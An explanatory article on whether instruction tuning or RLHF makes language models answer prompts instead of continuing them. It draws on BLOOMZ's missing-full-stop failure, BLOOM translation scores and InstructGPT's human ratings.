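# Human feedback and text continuation in proprietary and open instruction-tuned models

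## How a text predictor is trained to follow instructions

A language model given the prompt "Translate to English: Je t'aime" may write "I love you", or it may continue the French sentence.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To generate text, software uses these probabilities to pick a piece, adds it to the text and repeats. A continuation is output that extends the user's text instead of answering it. Instruction tuning is any further training that makes a model respond to instructions. One kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgements of a model's replies steer its training. People often credit RLHF when a model answers the user instead of continuing the text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used RLHF on early commercial models, while the makers of early downloadable models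 mostly did not. These models also differed in several other ways, so RLHF alone may not explain why some answered and others continued. Separating these influences starts with understanding what each stage of training does.

### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, a token covers three or four characters of English as a rule of thumb, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*. Pretraining, the first stage, takes a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

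$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the model's probability for the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model's predictions match the text.

A model with only this training is called a base model. The loss formula treats a request like any other string, so it doesn't penalize the model for failing to help. If a web page contains the words "Translate to English: Je t'aime", the next words might be the answer, the second line of a school exercise, or the rest of the French sentence. A model that predicts web pages well should spread its probability over all of these. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about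 Germany and then about Italy.

For this reason, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the next-token objective "misaligned" in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's first family of RLHF-trained instruction models. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task".

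A base model that continues a French passage when asked to translate it may still be able to translate it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that tuning "unlocks" abilities that the base model, GPT-3, already had, since the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Users had already been drawing on these abilities through prompt design, by writing text whose most likely continuation was the answer, such as a question followed by a new line and "A:". An end-of-input mark is anything that marks the end of the user's text for the model, such as a full stop, a newline or a special token.

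### How generation stops

The vocabulary contains a special end-of-sequence token. The software stops generating text when the model produces this token or the text reaches a length limit. In pretraining, the Qwen team places such a token after each document, because several documents often share one training sequence. A base model therefore learns to predict where a document ends, but it is not specifically trained to stop at the end of an answer.

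Lambert shows the result with Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, and the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly wrote "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 by further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model already had the fact, but it had not been trained to stop after answering.

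Chat models usually have another token that marks the end of a turn in a conversation. Most software checks only for an end-of-sequence token, so the Qwen team uses the end-of-turn token as the end-of-sequence token, according to another version of Qwen's *Key Concepts*.

### Tuning on examples

In multitask fine-tuning, researchers take datasets built for other purposes, rewrite them as instructions, and train the model on them. For example, sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not become questions about each pair, with "Yes" or "No" as the target. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are well-known examples. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues made BLOOMZ, another example, by fine-tuning the multilingual base model BLOOM on data in 46 languages (*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, 2022). BLOOM's pretraining used about 350 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning added 13 billion.

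Each training item for BLOOMZ consisted of an input, a space and a target. The paper's own illustration is "Translate to English: Je t'aime." (with a full stop) followed by "I love you." The researchers computed the loss on the target alone. With $x$ for the whole input and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the tokens of the target, the sum becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

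Dividing by $n$ gives a one-word answer the same weight as a long translation. Otherwise, this is the pretraining loss with the input masked out, so the model is trained to write what follows a finished request, but not the request itself. The only separator always present between the request and the answer is a space, so the user's text has to show that the request is finished. This is why BLOOMZ may continue the French when the full stop is missing.

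Older datasets are also unrepresentative of what people ask for, because their builders favoured tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that these two made up about 18% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Demonstration tuning, which practitioners often call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, also trains on pairs of prompt and reply, but someone has written or selected the replies for the purpose. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. For the very first models the contractors had to invent the instructions as well, because customers of the plain GPT-3 seldom sent any. (Presumably they had learned that a text predictor does better with a beginning to complete.)

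Some of those prompts called for a continuation. A user might supply the start of a story about a frog, and the contractors had to infer that the user wanted the rest of it. Demonstrations of this kind teach a model to continue a text when a person would read the prompt as a request for more.

Training on examples, without any preference data, can turn a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. In an exercise set by Lambert, the reader trains OLMo 2 1B, a base model with one billion parameters, on No Robots, a collection of roughly 10,000 human-made examples. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role labels. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. Lambert offers this as something for students to watch and gives no failure rates, so the exercise doesn't establish how reliable the change is.

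### Preference training

Preference training uses judgements of which of two or more replies is better, made by people or by models. RLHF is the version that fits a reward model to human comparisons and then applies reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. Contractors write demonstrations, and the researchers tune the base model on them.
2. Contractors rank several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers train a reward model to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
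3. The tuned model writes replies to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the model's parameters towards higher scores.

The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Its loss for one pair of replies is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

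where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the reply that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other reply, $\theta$ the parameters of the reward model and $r_\theta(x,y)$ its score for reply $y$. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference $z$ between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that a person prefers $y_w$.

For the earlier French prompt, $y_w$ is "I love you" and $y_l$ is more French. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 0.20. Contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues average the loss over these pairs.

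In the third step the researchers look for the model that makes the following as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and over replies $y$ that the model generates to them. $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to reply $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the demonstration-tuned model from the first step, which stays fixed, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the researchers choose. Averaged over replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. If the new model assigns some reply ten times its old probability, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with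 $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that reply's reward. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, so without a penalty, training can drift towards replies that score well but that people would not like. For the models they call InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also added a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, so those models continued to train as text predictors throughout the third step.

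There is a reasonable argument that RLHF is what stops models from continuing a prompt instead of answering it. Demonstration tuning only raises the probability of good replies, token by token, whereas preference training scores whole replies and can penalize bad ones. A continuation that loses a comparison with another reply gets a low reward, and the third step makes such continuations rarer.

The reward model can learn to score continuations of a request poorly only from comparisons in which someone ranked a continuation low. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from models already tuned on demonstrations. If those models rarely continued a request, the contractors had few continuations to mark down. Lambert describes the steps in a similar way, with supervised tuning turning a model that completes text into one that answers questions and the later steps improving the answers.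 However much each step contributes, comparing a base model with an RLHF model measures their combined effect.

Newer methods change parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model. Verifiable rewards, as Lambert calls them, are based on checking whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem.

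### Chat templates

All of this tuning needs a way to mark where the user's text stops and the reply starts. A chat template does this with fixed text and special tokens. In ChatML, a format from OpenAI that Qwen also uses, the translation request becomes a single string. The user's turn consists of an opening marker, the word "user", a line break, "Translate to English: Je t'aime" and a closing marker. After another line break, the string ends with the opening marker, the word "assistant" and a final line break. The model continues the string with "I love you." and the closing marker, at which point the software stops.

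The model is still predicting the next token. The most likely text after the assistant label is the start of a reply, because a reply always followed that label in tuning. The missing full stop should matter much less in this format, since the closing marker already shows that the French text has ended.

That holds only if the marks are present and the model has trained on them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used software library, describes the closing assistant label as a setting that the programmer switches on. Some models don't need the label, but for those that do, leaving the setting off removes a cue that a reply comes next. Formats also differ between models. Zephyr and Tülu, two open families, each have their own markers, and the Qwen team calls it crucial to use the model's own template.

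### Access and training are separate matters

Outsiders can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but they can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service. Neither term describes how a model was trained, and both types of model exist with every kind of tuning. In the grid below, each model's row shows the tuning that most distinguishes it. Preference-trained models have normally had demonstration tuning first.

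| Training | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only (base model) | BLOOM | davinci-002 |
| Multitask fine-tuning | BLOOMZ | GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data |
| Demonstration tuning | Alpaca | text-davinci-002 |
| Preference training | Tülu 3 | text-davinci-003 |

Ouyang and colleagues trained the T0 version of GPT-3 as a baseline for their experiments. Alpaca belongs to a group of models from early 2023. According to Lambert, their developers tuned Meta's LLaMA on a limited number of human-written items and a larger amount of machine-written text.

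Despite their similar names, OpenAI's davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 are different models. OpenAI's *davinci-002* lists davinci-002 among base models "not trained with instruction following". Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that text-davinci-002 had supervised tuning on human demonstrations and highly scored model samples, and describes text-davinci-003 as the one with true RLHF. Because people scored the samples, text-davinci-002 was trained with human feedback in a loose sense, but without reinforcement learning from that feedback.

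Proprietary base models are becoming hard to find. OpenAI labelled its plain text-completion interface "legacy" and said it had no plans for new public models there. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 to shut down on 28 September 2026, and it no longer lists the model among upcoming retirements. Anyone who wants to compare a base model with its tuned descendants now mostly has to use open-weight models. The Qwen team makes this easy by offering base and "-Instruct" versions of the same open model, and it also offers proprietary models.

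In the first years, the split between human feedback and text continuation matched the split between proprietary and open models. Lambert's history suggests this was because many groups doubted that they needed RLHF, and open groups in particular could not afford preference data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million. After DPO simplified the method, preference training became a normal part of releasing a good open model from late 2023.

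## The missing full stop and other recorded cases of continuation

The best-known case of a model extending an instruction appears in the model card for BLOOMZ, the page of notes that accompanies the download. BigScience, the open research project that made BLOOMZ, advises users there to make it "very clear when the input stops". It warns that BLOOMZ may continue the prompt "Translate to English: Je t'aime" if the full stop is missing.

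Muennighoff and colleagues list the same failure among their paper's limitations, under the heading "Unnatural prompting format". They say the model adds the extra French and then gives the translation. The user might get "beaucoup. I love you very much." (an invented example), where the English correctly translates a sentence the user never wrote.

Between them, the model card and the paper recommend four ways to end the prompt:

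- a full stop, as in "Translate to English: Je t'aime."
- a newline
- a label, as in "Translate to English: Je t'aime. Translation:"
- a question, as in "What is "Je t'aime." in English?"

The label and question examples both keep the full stop after "Je t'aime", so they don't show whether a label or a question would work without it.

Neither the card nor the paper gives a failure rate, so the failure could affect one such prompt in three or one in three hundred. The model "may" continue the French if the full stop is missing and will "most likely" answer if it is present. The warning is still good evidence that the failure exists, since developers have little reason to invent a fault in their own model.

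### Why a space was not enough

The likely cause is the single space between request and answer in the training data. Human-written prompts came from PromptSource, whose contributors wrote them with encoder-decoder models in mind. These models take the request and the answer separately, so the prompts often had no marker at the end of the request. BLOOM is a decoder-only model, which processes both as one string, so the team had to add a separator.

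A space is a weak separator because French also has spaces between words. A space after "Je t'aime" could be followed by "I", which would start an answer, or by "beaucoup", which would continue the French sentence.

The training loss does little to help the model tell these cases apart, because it is computed only on the target. If a training input contains "Je t'aime.", the loss doesn't reward the model for predicting the full stop after "aime" or penalize it for predicting more French there. Fine-tuning teaches the model to begin an answer where answers began in the data. When a sentence might be unfinished, the model's predictions probably still depend a lot on pretraining, in which French text was usually followed by more French.

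This explanation fits the design of BLOOMZ, but no experiment isolates it. Muennighoff and colleagues tried other ways to separate inputs from targets. Leaving the prompts as they were, or rewriting many of them, didn't significantly improve the results over using a space, and special tokens made them significantly worse. The team didn't report how often any of these versions continued the user's text.

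A simple formula separates the two things that must go right:

$$P(\text{good reply}) = P(F)\times P(R\mid F)$$

$F$ means that the model treats the input as finished, and $R$ means that it gives the right answer. $P(R\mid F)$ is the chance of a right answer once the model has started to answer. A reply that begins with more French counts as a failure here, even if a translation follows.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose BLOOMZ translates short French sentences correctly 90% of the time once it starts translating. With a full stop it treats the input as finished 95% of the time, and without one only 40% of the time. The chance of a good reply is then

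- with the full stop: $0.95\times0.90=0.855$, or about 86%
- without it: $0.40\times0.90=0.36$, or 36%.

The model's knowledge of French is the same with or without the full stop, but a tester who left out the full stops would measure 36% and might conclude that the model translates badly. Improving the translation from 90% to 99% would raise the score without the full stop only from 36% to about 40%.

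The score alone doesn't show which factor is low. A model that always detected the end of the input but translated only 36% of sentences correctly would get the same score. Someone has to read the outputs, or change the prompt and test again, to tell the two apart. RLHF could also raise either factor, so a higher score after training doesn't establish that the model has become better at recognizing the end of a request.

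### The same tuning data with a separate encoder

Muennighoff and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, on the same collection of tasks to produce mT0. Like BLOOMZ, mT0 had multitask fine-tuning and no training on human preferences. Its encoder processes the whole request, and its decoder then writes the answer as a separate text, so the decoder doesn't have to find the point where the French ends. This design brings $P(F)$ close to 1, with or without a full stop. Muennighoff and colleagues write that models of this type "do not suffer from this problem".

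This is the most useful comparison among the recorded cases, because one model that avoids the missing-full-stop problem without human feedback is enough to show that it can be done. The comparison doesn't show that RLHF would fail to fix BLOOMZ, since more than one method could solve the problem.

Comparing mT0 with BLOOMZ is weaker evidence that the encoder alone makes the difference. mT0's base model, mT5, was pretrained to fill in masked parts of a text, whereas BLOOM was pretrained to predict what comes next, so mT5 had less training in continuing text. mT5 was also pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as BLOOM, and the largest mT0 has 13 billion parameters, while the largest BLOOMZ has 176 billion. The claim that mT0 is exempt from the problem is based on the model's design and isn't backed by a count of outputs.

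A clear boundary does not guarantee a good answer either. In one of the paper's samples, mT0 responds to a request for an explanation with a question.

### Untuned BLOOM in translation

*Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (Bawden and Yvon, 2023) provides better numbers for BLOOM, the base model. It tested BLOOM's translations between English and French and between English and Hindi. The main prompt had the form "French: [sentence] = English:". The label at the end shows where the translation should go, and BLOOM usually started in the right language but went wrong afterwards.

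In one sample, BLOOM was given a sentence about a man who had designed a Wi-Fi doorbell. It translated the sentence into English, then added an equals sign, the label "Spanish:" and a Spanish version, followed by German and Italian ones. The repetition continued until the output reached the maximum length, and Bawden and Yvon call this kind of repetition very common. In another sample, BLOOM correctly translated two sentences about tigers, then went on in French about where tigers live and how fast they run. In BLOOMZ's reported failure, the continuation comes before the answer.

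To separate translation quality from this overrun, Bawden and Yvon scored the outputs twice. The second time, they kept only the first translation, deleting everything after a newline or after a new label such as "= Spanish:". They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of an output matches a reference translation. Surplus text lowers it, because the extra words match nothing in the reference. These are the scores on news text from WMT 2014, a standard translation test, with no worked example in the prompt:

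| Direction | BLOOM, full output | BLOOM, after cutting | mT0, full output | mT0, after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 14.9 | 32.2 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| French to English | 15.5 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| English to Hindi | 6.8 | 12.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Hindi to English | 12.1 | 24.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

On the full outputs, mT0 looks like a much better translator than BLOOM. After cutting, BLOOM leads in three of the four directions. Most of the gap on this test came from BLOOM's failure to stop, and a simple rule applied after generation removed it without any training. The scores for mT0 hardly change, which suggests that it already stopped in the right place. (BLOOM is the far larger model, so the two columns of cut scores don't measure what tuning did to translation ability.)

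On another test set, Flores-101, mT0 appears much further ahead, scoring 60.1 from French to English against BLOOM's 2.7. Cutting raises BLOOM's score to 40.3. mT0's remaining lead is hard to trust, because its fine-tuning data included Flores-200, an extended version of the same test. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ tuned on that data. It scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on Flores when translating into eight of the languages they tried. But on two other test sets, it scored almost zero from English into three of those languages, Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. Tan and colleagues conclude that it had memorized the Flores translations. They didn't test mT0, but it was tuned on the same data, so the WMT scores are safer to compare.

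A single worked example in the prompt also helped BLOOM. The score for its uncut output rose from 14.9 to 27.8 for English to French, and from 15.5 to 34.6 for French to English. The example shows the model what kind of text is wanted and where it ends. But the problem remained on DiaBLa, a set of informal dialogues, where BLOOM scored only 12.1 for French to English with one example, and 41.4 after its output was cut.

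Bawden and Yvon didn't count the overlong outputs, so the scores reflect how much damage these outputs did but not how many there were. They used an automatic language identifier on the truncated outputs to count those in the wrong language. With no worked example, 509 of 2,507 translations into Hindi, about 20%, were not in Hindi, and 476 of those were in English, the source language. The wrong language also appeared in 189 of 3,003 translations into French, about 6%, and in less than 2% of translations into English from either Hindi or French. One worked example reduced the Hindi failures to 76 and the French ones to 44.

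An English output in place of a Hindi one might continue the English sentence, repeat it or rephrase it. The identifier can't distinguish between these, so these counts are not rates of continuation.

The prompt's wording also mattered. Of the seven prompts that Bawden and Yvon compared, the worst overall was a question: "What is the French translation of the sentence: [sentence]?" About half of the outputs that should have been in French were in another language, mostly English. With the Hindi version of this prompt, only 10 outputs were in Hindi. BigScience recommends a question as one of the fixes for BLOOMZ, so a form that marks the end of a request for a tuned model may not do so for its base model. A text predictor can continue a question as if it were the first in a list of questions. The researchers who introduced GPT-3 had apparently used a similar question followed by "A:", which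 makes that continuation less likely.

*Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation* (2024) compares BLOOM and BLOOMZ in a footnote. The prompts for both models contained two similar sentences with their translations. BLOOMZ gave only the required output, but BLOOM kept generating text, and anything it wrote on a new line had to be removed. The footnote describes data preparation and gives no counts. Still, it is a case in which multitask fine-tuning, without preference training, coincided with stopping after the required output.

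### Stopping too soon

BLOOMZ also had the opposite problem of writing too little. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model completes a Python function from its opening lines and a description of what it should do. BLOOMZ's solutions averaged 144 characters, about 42% fewer than BLOOM's 247. (The paper's main text gives the difference as 70% fewer, but the averages in the appendix show that BLOOM wrote about 70% more.) BLOOM also wrote 17 times as many comments.

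Short code can be good, and both solutions in the paper's side-by-side example are correct. But overall, BLOOM solved 15.5% of HumanEval problems in a single attempt, compared with 12.1% for BLOOMZ. HumanEval problems require a continuation, which is what a base model has learned to produce.

The team blames the short texts in the fine-tuning data, where most tasks are single sentences. But the code targets in that data averaged 531 characters, more than twice the length of BLOOM's solutions. If the team is right, the tendency to stop early must have carried over to code from other kinds of task.

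Longer texts suffered more. The team fine-tuned a test version of BLOOMZ with 7.1 billion parameters for 13 billion tokens and had it translate documents between English and French. The reference translations averaged 1,965 characters. The model wrote 122 on average and scored 0.00, since BLEU also penalizes outputs that are much shorter than the reference. The team then tried four remedies separately:

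| Change | Average output in characters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 0.00 |
| Stop fine-tuning at 6 billion tokens | 155 | 0.00 |
| Give long targets more weight in the loss | 364 | 0.06 |
| Add more tasks with long answers | 136 | 0.06 |
| Force at least 768 tokens of output | 3,072 | 9.05 |

The last remedy involves no training. The software ignores the end-of-sequence token's probability until the output reaches the minimum length, so the model has to keep writing. A score of 9 is still low, and the outputs were more than 50% longer than the references. But the gain shows that the model could translate more of the document than it did by default, much as cutting BLOOM's output revealed better translations.

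For the released models, the team added long tasks and stopped fine-tuning early. The largest BLOOMZ is a checkpoint taken after only 2.09 billion tokens of fine-tuning. Giving long targets more weight lowered accuracy by 10% on language understanding tasks, so the team didn't do it.

The early stopping complicates the usual contrast between models that answer and models that continue. Multitask fine-tuning had taught BLOOMZ to end its text, sometimes too early, but BLOOMZ had learned less reliably to recognize where the user's text ended.

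### GPT-3 and the end of the document

Continuation also occurs in proprietary models. Ouyang and colleagues print several examples from GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT. One prompt, in French, asks for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, also in French, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man on an adventure in a distant era, and a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, wrote a story about the frog.

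GPT-3 continued the French prompt even though it ended with a full stop, the mark that BLOOMZ needs. A full stop ends a sentence but not necessarily the document, and a sentence that sets a writing exercise may well come from a page of such exercises. Ending the prompt with a label would make an answer more likely than another exercise. One sample prompt for BLOOMZ, for example, asks for a fairy tale and ends with "Story (in Spanish):".

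Another prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, then gives the recipe. The text ends, again with a full stop, after the cook assembles the dish but before it goes into the oven. GPT-3 supplied the missing baking step but no list. InstructGPT began in almost the same way, with "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes", and then listed the ingredients.

InstructGPT was tuned on demonstrations and with RLHF, yet it completed the user's text before carrying out the instruction, as Muennighoff and colleagues describe BLOOMZ doing. One sample can't show how often InstructGPT did this, but it does show that human feedback didn't remove continuation completely. This might be partly because InstructGPT kept training on ordinary text during RLHF, though nobody has tested that explanation on this prompt.

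The samples are a poor basis for estimating rates. Ouyang and colleagues chose the frog prompt to illustrate a behaviour, and the recipe is one of five prompts picked from 15 to show a range of tasks. They didn't select among the outputs. Another of the five prompts contains a news article and three numbered questions, which GPT-3 answered in order.

The paper gives one rough frequency. When asked what a certain list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 answered about 50% of the time. In the printed sample, it instead wrote four options for a multiple-choice question. The figure covers a single prompt with no special formatting, and the paper notes that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting.

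Either demonstration tuning or RLHF could have taught InstructGPT to write the story about the frog. The researchers also sampled GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7 and InstructGPT at 1. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. They chose the lower value for GPT-3 because it does badly at high temperatures, and they say the difference put InstructGPT at a slight disadvantage.

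## Human ratings of models with and without preference training

The frog story is a single prompt, but Ouyang and colleagues also had people compare outputs across a test set. The idea that human feedback makes a model follow instructions came mainly from those ratings.

### The ratings from 2022

The contractors who produced the training data also gave the main ratings. Over 96% of that data was in English, so the ratings provide almost no evidence of how well the models handle requests in French.

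The test prompts came from customers who had no prompts in the training data. Contractors compared the models' outputs, scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. The results formed a ladder:

1. GPT-3 did worst.
2. GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix did better. The prefix is a text with worked examples that goes in front of the user's prompt. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good ones, and the team kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.
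3. GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations did better again.
4. The RLHF models did best.

This table gives the head-to-head results for InstructGPT. The margins of error are between 2 and 4 percentage points.

| InstructGPT's opponent | Contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data | 79% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations | 73% |
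| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71% |

GPT-3 with a prefix and the demonstration-tuned model did about equally well against InstructGPT, so the table doesn't quite match the ranking. With these margins, the order of those two models is uncertain.

Contractors preferred even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion, which means size doesn't explain InstructGPT's lead. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own raters.

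Adding a prefix to GPT-3's prompts, which involves no training, cut the odds in InstructGPT's favour from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. A good part of GPT-3's disadvantage therefore came from the way people prompted it. Of the results here, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the usual account of human feedback.

The 85% is also hard to translate into a rate of continuation. Let $c$ be the share of prompts on which GPT-3 extends the text when it should answer, and suppose it loses all of those comparisons. Let $q$ be InstructGPT's share of wins on the remaining prompts. Its overall share is then

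$$W = c + (1-c)\,q$$

If the two models' answers are equally good, $q$ is 0.5, and $c$ must be 0.70 to produce the observed 0.85. If InstructGPT wins 70% of the comparisons in which both models answer, $c$ is 0.50. If GPT-3 never continues the prompt, better answers account for the whole result. The 85% is therefore compatible with any continuation rate from 0 to 70%, assuming that InstructGPT always answers and its answers are at least as good as GPT-3's. With the few-shot prefix, the upper limit drops to 42%.

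The yes-or-no question about failing to follow the instruction comes closer to measuring text continuation. InstructGPT also failed less often than GPT-3 on this question. But the question also covers replies that attempt the wrong task, and the published result combines models of different sizes.

Continuing the text is sometimes the right response to a prompt. Contractors labelled 15.5% of the prompts used to train the reward model as "continuation style", and a rater who marked down every continuation would have misjudged many of the responses to them.

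### How much came from the demonstrations

Of the study's comparisons, the one with FLAN and T0 comes closest to testing human feedback against the kind of tuning that BLOOMZ had. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. On the 1-to-7 scale, both models scored higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with a prefix, and lower than the demonstration-tuned model.

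When contractors compared outputs directly, the T0 model won only 26.8% of the time against the demonstration-tuned model, and the FLAN model 29.8%. The paper calls the two models "slightly worse", which undersells a loss in more than 70% of comparisons. None of the three models had preference training, so RLHF can't explain this gap. (The researchers did use the reward model to choose which checkpoint of each to keep, so a little preference data had influenced all three.)

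By this measure, moving from T0 data to demonstrations helped about as much as moving from demonstrations to RLHF. The demonstration-tuned model beat T0 73% of the time, and InstructGPT beat the demonstration-tuned model 73% of the time. Multiplying the odds would predict that InstructGPT beats T0 about 88% of the time, but the contractors preferred it 79% of the time. That 79% can't all be credited to human preferences.

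The researchers attribute this result mostly to the data, since customers mainly wanted open-ended writing and ideas, while the older datasets favour tasks that a program can mark. A model tuned to give short, checkable answers will tend to get lower ratings when the prompt asks for an advertisement or a story, even if it recognizes that the prompt is a request. The researchers also suspect that public datasets contain too narrow a range of inputs.

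Comparing the model trained on demonstrations with the RLHF model raises a similar problem, because the prompts changed along with the training signal. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts in the demonstration data, and customers wrote only 1,430. The reward model's training data included 26,584 customer prompts, and the reinforcement learning used only customer prompts. InstructGPT was therefore trained on far more prompts like those in the test. A cleaner comparison would tune another copy of GPT-3 on demonstrations for the same customer prompts. Later experiments that vary one training stage at a time come closer to this.

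### Prompts written for a model that answers

Customers wrote the test prompts for an early version of InstructGPT that had been tuned only on demonstrations. Many are just an instruction or question, such as "Who built the statue of liberty?", with no other text to indicate to a text predictor that an answer comes next. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

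In response, the researchers ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. These prompts more often set up a pattern for the model to complete. One is a request for baby names, followed by a numbered list that has "Alfred" and "Theo" as its first two items and stops at the number 3. Another ends with "A:" after a question about Leonardo da Vinci. The results didn't change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger model sizes. The researchers left GPT-3 with a prefix out of this test because the prompts already suited GPT-3.

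This is a good reply to the objection that the test was biased against GPT-3. It also suggests that InstructGPT's advantage involved more than avoiding unwanted continuations, since GPT-3 is unlikely to misinterpret a pattern like the list of names. The evidence would be stronger if the paper had separated these prompts from the plain instructions that customers also sent to GPT-3, such as "Name some rare gems".

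The ranking was different on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model continues them offensively. Contractors rated the outputs of three 175-billion-parameter models on 1,729 of these prompts, partly for how well each output continued the opening. The demonstration-tuned model scored lowest for continuity, and contractors liked it least, even less than GPT-3. The researchers suggest that it may have written very short or broken replies. So whether demonstration tuning improves a model's ratings depends on whether the prompts call for an answer or a continuation.

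### The loss on public tasks

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on public datasets, where a program scores the answers. Plain RLHF lowered scores relative to GPT-3 on several of them: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending of a passage), and WMT 2015 French-to-English translation. They call this an "alignment tax".

The researchers mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the drop in performance on every dataset, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. They also tried a stronger KL penalty to keep the model closer to its starting point, but this significantly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD or DROP.

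Contractors' preferences hardly changed when the pretraining updates were added or left out, so the human ratings did not show a loss that the automatic tests detected. This is probably because the customers' prompts contained little of what those tests measure. For example, only 2.6% of the prompts were questions about a supplied text.

The translation result is directly relevant to the "Je t'aime" example because it shows that a model can become more willing to answer a request while scoring worse on the task requested. People preferred InstructGPT, but it wasn't the better choice for translating French on WMT 2015.

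### Current votes on open and proprietary models

Today's leading chat models, both open and proprietary, normally receive preference training, so nobody could use them to repeat the 2022 comparison. Current rankings based on human votes mostly measure the remaining difference between open-weight and proprietary models that have both had this training.

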